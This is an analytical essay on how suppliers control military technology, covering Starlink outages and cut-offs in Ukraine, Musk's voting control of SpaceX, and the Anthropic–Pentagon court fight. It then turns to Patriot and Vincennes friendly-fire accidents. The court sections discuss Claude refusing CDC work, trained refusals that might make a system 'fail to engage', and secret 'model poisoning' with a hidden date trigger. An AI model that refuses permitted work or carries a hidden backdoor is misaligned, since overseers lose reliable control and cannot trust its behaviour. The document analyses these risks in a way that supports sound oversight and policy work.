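On July 24, 2025, Starlink failed around the world for several hours. SpaceX blamed an internal software problem. A Ukrainian commander wrote that the service was down "across the entire front", and reported two and a half hours later that it was back. The outage affected far more of the front than the Kherson order did. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone ordered the outage, and a deliberate act against Ukraine seems very unlikely because paying customers everywhere lost service too.

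The US Navy had similar trouble the following month. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage left two dozen uncrewed boats floating off the coast of California during a test and stopped operations for almost an hour. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the failure to August 18 and reports that it affected parts of North America. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the details but said that the military uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network.

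The boats had already had problems in April 2025, before either outage. According to the same Reuters story, carried by NDTV, a Navy safety report found that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection when the Navy ran several boats and flying drones at once, because controlling them used so much data. The Navy also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

Engineers call the loss of a machine's connection to its operator a lost link. Drifting is a fairly safe response during a test off California, but in a battle it would make the boats easy targets. The outage created the same dilemma for designers as jamming does in Ukraine, though no enemy was involved.

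Software faults and owners' decisions call for different remedies. Better testing would make another outage like the one in July 2025 less likely, while a contract might forbid the owner to order service cut off. A second network from another company helps against both.

### Contracts, registers and second suppliers

Ukraine was in a weak position to demand guarantees in 2022 because SpaceX was paying for much of its Starlink service. Musk said the company's spending on Ukraine would reach $100 million by the end of that year. In mid-October he wrote that SpaceX could not fund the service indefinitely, but the next day he wrote that it would continue to do so. Poland and the United States had begun donating terminals by then, and Poland later paid for subscriptions too.

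SpaceX also restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said that SpaceX had never intended the service for offensive purposes and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it for purposes such as drone attacks. She didn't say what the steps were, and Reuters could not determine whether the Kherson shutdown was one of them.

In mid-2023 the US Department of Defense agreed to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, in a deal that the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. The agreement gave SpaceX a large paying customer that could hold it to terms. Neither side disclosed those terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Musk may still withdraw coverage from an area, whether he must ask the Pentagon first, or what he would owe if he withdrew it in breach of the agreement.

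Ukraine and SpaceX have also worked together to cut off Russian troops who had obtained Starlink terminals. In early February 2026 they introduced a register of approved terminals, and unregistered ones in Ukraine stopped working. SpaceX had already begun limiting service for terminals moving at high speed, which made it harder for Russia to steer drones over the network. Musk said the measures against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked.

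This cut-off was also deliberate, but the Ukrainian government wanted it, and the register is a good example of access control. It also shows why it would be hard to ask SpaceX to give up the power to exclude terminals, since a network without that power would serve the Russian army as well as the Ukrainian one. Speed limits are less precise, because a fast-moving terminal may belong to either side. The Starshield restrictions that reportedly made Ukrainian missions fail in November 2026 were also speed limits. Somebody chose those limits, but that doesn't show that anyone meant the missions to fail.

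Governments outside the war have also been wary of relying on Starlink. In Italy, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that Musk's word was not enough, and that the country needed assurances that nobody could shut the service down. Taiwan, wary of Musk's business interests in China, is developing its own satellite network. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, said that in wartime "you want duplicated systems", even though they cost more. Duplication was still difficult in mid-2025, when SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit and OneWeb, its nearest rival, had about 650. An analyst at the consultancy Novaspace said that no existing system could replace Starlink.

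The United States has more leverage over SpaceX than Ukraine does, but it also depends on the company, with which it had contracts worth about $22 billion in 2025. That year, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already had to examine whether it counted as notice to terminate a contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the government needed contractual assurances that Musk would not cut off its services.

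### How one shareholder controls a company

In an ordinary company, directors could dismiss a chief executive who switched off a customer's army. But shareholders elect the directors, so a founder who is chief executive and has voting control can choose directors who will not dismiss a founder for this.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 of them, and each carries ten votes. Other investors hold 900 shares with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 votes out of 1,900, or about 52.6%, while owning 10% of the company. More generally, someone who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, all with ten votes each, against one vote for everyone else's, has this fraction of the votes:

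10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

The result passes one half when *s* passes one eleventh, about 9.1%. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has shares of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), a web article. The formula gives almost exactly 60% for 13% ownership.

SpaceX has the same ten-to-one arrangement. It sold shares to the public in June 2026 and announced when the sale closed that the banks had taken up their full option on extra shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would hold about 82.3% of the votes in that case. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), a European document published two days later, put the figure at 83.5%. The difference has no practical effect on his control.

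According to the European prospectus, Musk holds about 849 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and about 5.2 billion Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. More than 98% of his roughly 53 billion votes therefore come from the Class B shares.

Class B holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate group. Musk therefore needs only a majority of the Class B votes to choose most of the directors, even if he held less than half of all votes. Pension officials objected to this before the sale, writing, from slightly different figures, that he would own 42% of the equity and control 79% of the votes. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board (Fortune, 2026). The officials pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose these posts only by voting against himself.

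SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Through his majority of SpaceX's votes, Musk now controls the launch business, the satellite network, a leading AI model and the data centres behind it. SpaceX also describes itself as the US government's primary launch provider.

Because Musk has voting control, nobody inside the company could dismiss him after an order like the one over Kherson. A court can still enforce a contract, a government can cancel one, and engineers can resign.

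At Tesla, Musk's car company, every ordinary share has one vote, so he can't use the same arrangement. According to the article on his plans for SpaceX, he had a 13% stake in Tesla, which a new pay package could raise to about 25%. Tesla's shareholders approved that package in November 2025, but he receives the extra shares only if the company meets a series of targets, including the delivery of a million robots. Even if he held 25%, the other shareholders could outvote him, though they would need to be fairly united.

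### The "robot army" remark

In October 2025, during the argument over that pay package and about two weeks before the vote, Musk told investors on an earnings call that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had at least a "strong influence" over it. He said he meant influence, not control, and that he feared shareholders might remove him after he had built it.

Musk was talking about Optimus, a humanoid robot that Tesla is developing for factory and household work. Optimus is not a weapon, and he seems to have used "army" to mean a very large number of robots, so the remark is poor evidence that he wants a military force. It does show that he considered control over that many robots important enough to bargain over, even though Tesla does not make weapons.

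Musk had repeatedly said that shareholders should be able to remove him. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes, enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". In July 2025 he told investors that his control should not prevent them from throwing him out if he went crazy. This is a sensible principle, close to what people who worry about concentrated control would ask for. SpaceX, which runs the network that armies use, does not meet it.

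### The 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI

Eight years earlier, Musk had discussed a much larger version of the same problem with his OpenAI co-founders. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and its leaders were working out how to set up a company that could raise more money. Musk wanted initial control of the company and said that his control would diminish quickly as the board grew.

In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). Sutskever acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want such control, but wrote that the negotiations had suggested otherwise. The founders had all worried that Demis Hassabis, who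 led the rival company DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever thought it made no sense to respond by creating a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

The same email included a question about why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to it as a nonprofit. He left the board the following year. The emails became public through the lawsuit he later brought against OpenAI.

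They are evidence of what two founders feared during a negotiation in which both had a stake. They don't prove that Musk planned to dominate anyone, but Sutskever's argument didn't depend on that. He objected to what the structure would allow, and his objection would apply equally to Altman or anyone else in the same position.

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on May 18 and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, as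 Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

### The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest

In Crimea and Kherson, SpaceX could only provide or withhold a connection. It has since reportedly tried to also supply the software to direct the drones. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. The contest has $100 million in prize money. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the contest in January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare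 Group, part of US Special Operations Command.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for its information about the two companies, and entering a contest is not the same as supplying a weapon. Still, the entry departed from Musk's earlier opposition to making "new tools for killing people".

If SpaceX did supply such a system and Starlink carried its signals, one shareholder's votes would control the company behind both the software and the link. The company could then cut off a swarm's orders, and could in principle also alter its behaviour through an update, which a commander would find much harder to notice than a dead connection. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by inspecting updates or running the swarm over its own network. Sikorski recommends a second supplier, but that would be harder to arrange here, because replacing a swarm's control software takes more work than pointing an antenna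 at a different satellite.

Anthropic also submitted a proposal, while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google used its power as a supplier to refuse before any unit depended on its software, so the Pentagon could turn to another competitor, whereas the troops near Beryslav had no replacement ready when their terminals stopped working.

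## The court fight over Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to two court rulings on how much control a supplier keeps over an AI model after delivering it. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a closely related Pentagon decision against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Neomi Rao, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

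The judges applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. The cases also produced an unusually detailed public account of a supplier's technical powers, because the government had to state its fears and Anthropic had to explain what it could do.

### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to expand its use of AI. Military users had access to a separate set of models, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these limits were in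 force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made such a clause compulsory in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

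A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who sets the limits. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the limits depend on the law and on how the government interprets it, and either can change during the contract.

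On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months.

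The formal designations followed in March under two statutes. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in Lin's court in California and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit.

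Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court control over how the department obtains AI during a war.

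### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

In written declarations, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector described the company's access to its models on military systems. Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it hands a model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. After that, the model cannot change by itself, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what military users ask it to do. A monitoring program on Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block requests.

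Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble the intended work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

All this comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it. Lin accepted it because the government offered no evidence against it, and that is weaker support than an independent inspection would provide. But the Pentagon had the models on its own systems and a strong reason to contradict Anthropic. It had also begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

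If the declarations are right, Anthropic could not shut off a model already in service. It could at most decline to provide the next model, whereas SpaceX staff could end Starlink coverage over Kherson from their own offices. A cloud company that runs the servers could presumably turn them off, but the case did not test this because the government accused only Anthropic.

### The claim that the government dropped

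The Pentagon initially claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a battle. The only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines.

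On March 17 Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Department of Defense's new name for itself).

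Lin took the change as a sign that officials had looked for reasons after making the decision. She also cited an email Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email is strong evidence, because officials do not usually rush to sign a contract with a company they expect to sabotage them. She gave similar weight to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The threat seems less convincing, because a department can depend on a supplier and distrust it at the same time.

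The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly train a later version of Claude to act on the company's own moral and policy judgements, which government lawyers called "model poisoning". Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, and Lin found that this distrust was based on the company's public statements and its stance in the negotiations.

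### Why training and future updates were enough on appeal

Katsas and Rao did not need the abandoned claim because they found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the decision by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in FASCSA implies malice, as the words around it do. The majority disagreed, and noted that Section 3252 is worded differently. Not having to show malice made the government's task much easier, because a company that openly builds limits into its product can influence how the product behaves without meaning any harm.

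The majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government work. According to the news site MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Military Times quotes him on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

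Lin had considered one such refusal and given it little weight. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system, but it shows that a supplier's limits can block work that neither the supplier nor the customer meant to block.

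The rulings appear to conflict on whether Anthropic can enforce its usage policy technologically. Lin wrote that it cannot, whereas Katsas thought it could do so through training. Both may be right, because they may be describing different times. Anthropic cannot intervene to enforce its policy once the Pentagon has a model. Before delivery, however, it can train the model to decline certain tasks, and the model will keep declining them on a military network that Anthropic cannot reach.

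It is harder to say whether this makes Anthropic a special risk. Every company that trains a model shapes what the model will refuse, and Lin pointed out that many suppliers of military software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. At the appeals hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those worries apply to Anthropic's competitors too. The argument for singling out Anthropic has to rest on its willingness to enforce limits the Pentagon had rejected, and the company had stated those limits openly.

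### Contract terms, trained refusals and updates

In fearing a "veto", the government treated three different means of control as one. Contract terms, one of the three, bind the Pentagon only if it keeps its word or a court enforces them. Lin found that the exclusions for Claude Gov were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the department used the model. A Pentagon office could have violated them for months without Anthropic knowing. Even if the company had found out, it could only have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model. The two exclusions were therefore weak protection against a government determined to misuse AI.

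A trained refusal works without a court or a witness. But the supplier cannot turn it on at a chosen moment, and the model must infer the user's purpose from the request. If an officer asks it to pick out the armoured vehicles in a set of photographs, the request may look the same whether the answer goes into an intelligence report or straight to a drone. A model trained to avoid autonomous warfare would then either miss many forbidden uses or refuse much ordinary work. Katsas's concern about unexpected failure is most persuasive here.

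Testing should catch most refusals of this kind, because testers can give the model the tasks the military plans to use it for. Testing is less certain to catch a hidden trigger, such as the date used in Anthropic's insecure-code experiment. The "poisoning" worry therefore makes technical sense, and it would apply to any supplier with a reason to deceive. The government identified no sign that Anthropic had poisoned a model or planned to.

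An update gives a supplier a new chance to change the model's behaviour, but only if the customer installs it. The Pentagon can keep the old model, but the disadvantage of doing so grows as competitors and enemies get better ones, which gradually gives the supplier leverage. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, in April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's ban. Ten days later, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on it. Lin saw the talks as further evidence that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. They also suggest that governments find it hard to stay away from a leading supplier.

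### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It planned to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons partly through the cloud-only deployment and automated filters described earlier. Amodei reportedly wrote to his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just replaced his company, but the cloud-only rule can be tested without relying on his opinion.

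In the earlier example of a drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles, a model in a data centre could read the intelligence reports, choose the valley, rank the likely targets and set the drone's search area and time limit. An officer might study that plan for an hour or approve it in two seconds. Although the drone would carry a small classifier from another company and nothing made by OpenAI, the cloud model would still have made most of the choices that led to the attack.

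The mesh networks that Anthropic pointed to could even let the model pick the target while the drone was in the air. A cloud-only rule restricts only where the computer is, so it doesn't determine whether a person or the model selects the target.

The rule has some benefit because a cloud model cannot guide a drone that jamming has cut off. OpenAI's models would stop guiding the attack when the commander can no longer call it off. Another company's software would probably take over, so the rule might keep only OpenAI's models, rather than all AI, out of the decision.

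Cloud deployment can also give the supplier more power during an operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs live filters on military requests has the technical means to block one, which is close to what Michael first accused Anthropic of having. The reported terms of OpenAI's contract forbid it to block lawful uses, so the Pentagon was relying on a contract to prevent such interference. Anthropic had likewise relied on a contract to limit how the Pentagon used its model.

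### The argument over a supplier's veto

Unlike a company's managers, an elected government answers to voters and courts for what its forces do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The objection to his two exclusions is that they could still let the company make some of those decisions, because it is unclear exactly what "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" cover. If an officer has to ask the company how it interprets those terms, the company gains a say in the operation.

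Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael's account comes from one side of a lawsuit. If his account is accurate, Anthropic would have been approving individual operations, although only those that the contract otherwise prohibited. An absolute ban would have involved the company less in the military's daily decisions than a ban with exceptions granted by phone.

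Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. The appeals court nonetheless cited a dispute over an overseas operation as a source of uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as expected. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The problem would grow if every supplier set its own limits, because soldiers would then work under many different sets of private rules that voters could not change.

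One argument for letting suppliers refuse is that the government's own lawyers initially decide what counts as "lawful". Courts may take years to correct them, and may never hear about a secret programme. A supplier's refusal may then be one of the few outside obstacles to a head of government who misuses the weapon. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave, including their "failure modes". An army can sensibly want to hear about those failures even if it does not want the company's views on surveillance.

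A refusal before the contract is signed does much less damage than a cut-off during a battle, because the customer knows the limits and can buy elsewhere. Lawfare, a legal publication, ran the argument that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a supplier, since ordinary procurement law already allows it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. But she struck down the punishment that went beyond that choice, above all the order barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work. The government conceded that no statute allowed that order.

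Henderson thought the FASCSA designation itself went too far. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection could also become a supply-chain risk. On free speech, the majority said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. On that view, a supplier may criticise the government freely but can still lose far more than one contract for insisting on its limits.

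How much a company's refusal limits the government depends on whether the government has another supplier. The Pentagon had OpenAI's agreement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for anything OpenAI allowed. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, its refusal would have been a far stronger check on unlawful orders. It would also have given a few executives power over a lawful government, which is what people object to in Musk's case.

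Limits that a supplier publishes and the customer tests before relying on the product are easier to defend than a switch the supplier can use without warning. Such limits let a company refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and they give a commander time to find a replacement. Anthropic's two exclusions seem to have met that standard, but the reported telephone exceptions would not have, and neither would a secretly trained refusal.

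### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the petition repeats all of the company's arguments. The firm says such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed but sees better odds here because of Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

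The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. While the September decision stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors may have to trace where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic against the wider ban, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government would probably appeal against that ruling too.

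## Accidents in which operators lost control

Neither court in the Anthropic case had an example of an AI model failing inside a weapon. In most of the best-known accidents with automated military machines, the machine fired or moved when its operators would have wanted it to stop, whereas Katsas worried about a system that might "fail to engage".

Few of these machines were strictly autonomous weapons. In some cases a crew approved each launch, and in others the machine was unarmed. These accidents are still the closest thing to a record of how automation fails while people are in charge of it.

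### A British jet over Kuwait

Late on March 22, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and its crew can fire missiles at those classified as hostile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

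The Tornado had just begun its descent when it appeared on the radar display of the battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles. The display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent it an electronic query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired at it.

The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

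The electronic query should have caught the mistake. Allied aircraft carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers such queries automatically with a code. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. A ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission. Allied aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, though the simpler mode would not have helped if the Tornado's whole device had lost power.

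The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing causes, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that a computer made the decision. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

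That left the crew's judgement as the last safeguard. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. They could not have known this, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

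US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's broken IFF. The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules, the software's criteria and the training. The British findings seem more useful, partly because they include faults on the British side.

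### A US Navy jet eleven days later

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, after two Patriot batteries mistook his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary of the military's investigation did not explain how they did so or why both batteries made the same mistake. It is therefore unclear how long the crews had to decide, or whether following the procedures would have saved White.

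If both batteries ran the same classification software on similar radar data, they could easily have shared an error, so a matching classification on the second battery's display would have been weak confirmation of the first.

The findings took more than 20 months to appear. One reason was that General John Abizaid, the head of US Central Command, had asked for a review of them, according to a Washington Post article available through the AI Incident Database. The official who explained the delay did not know the outcome of the review.

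### What the army knew about Patriot before the war

John Hawley studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory at the request of the general who ran the army's air defence centre. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reported that a series of operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, so neither mistake should have been a complete surprise. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it.

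The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, concluded that the encrypted mode of identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had ever won enough support to fix it. They also found that air defence systems shared much less data than people tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

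Patriot crews were out of practice at telling aircraft apart. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley adds that training consisted largely of rote drills and that the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

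Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one should question it. He didn't put most of the blame on the operators, who had done what the army taught them. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually added automation until the crew's main job was to supervise a computer. Hardly anyone had worked out which tasks this left for people, or whether people could do them.

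This diagnosis deserves some caution, because the general who asked for the study already believed that operators lacked vigilance and that they trusted the automation completely. The evidence about the earlier tests is stronger, because they took place before there was an accident to explain.

Patriot's mistakes also had a lot to do with numbers. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose that Patriot attacks every one of the nine missiles and also wrongly attacks a fraction *f* of the friendly flights. The share of its engagements that are mistakes is then:

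41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9)

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make *f* about 1 in 20,000, and the share of wrong launches is 2 in 11, or 18%, which is the figure Hawley gives for US Patriot units. For the share to fall to 1%, *f* would have to be about 1 in 450,000. Because enemies are so rare, a classifier can be right about almost every aircraft and still cause an unacceptable share of wrong launches.

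The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. But engineers had automated the system because a crew that stops to think about each target may lose under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot almost certainly stopped all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and none caused damage or deaths.

Patriot has also failed by not firing. In 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A government report quoted in an article on the AI Incident Database attributed the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. Slower, more sceptical crews would save some aircraft but might let some missiles through.

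### USS Vincennes: an airliner shot down under human control

The worst accident of this kind happened on July 3, 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had an automated combat system, Aegis, but its officers decided to fire, so more human control would not have prevented the accident.

The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He had less than four minutes between hearing of the possible threat and deciding to shoot.

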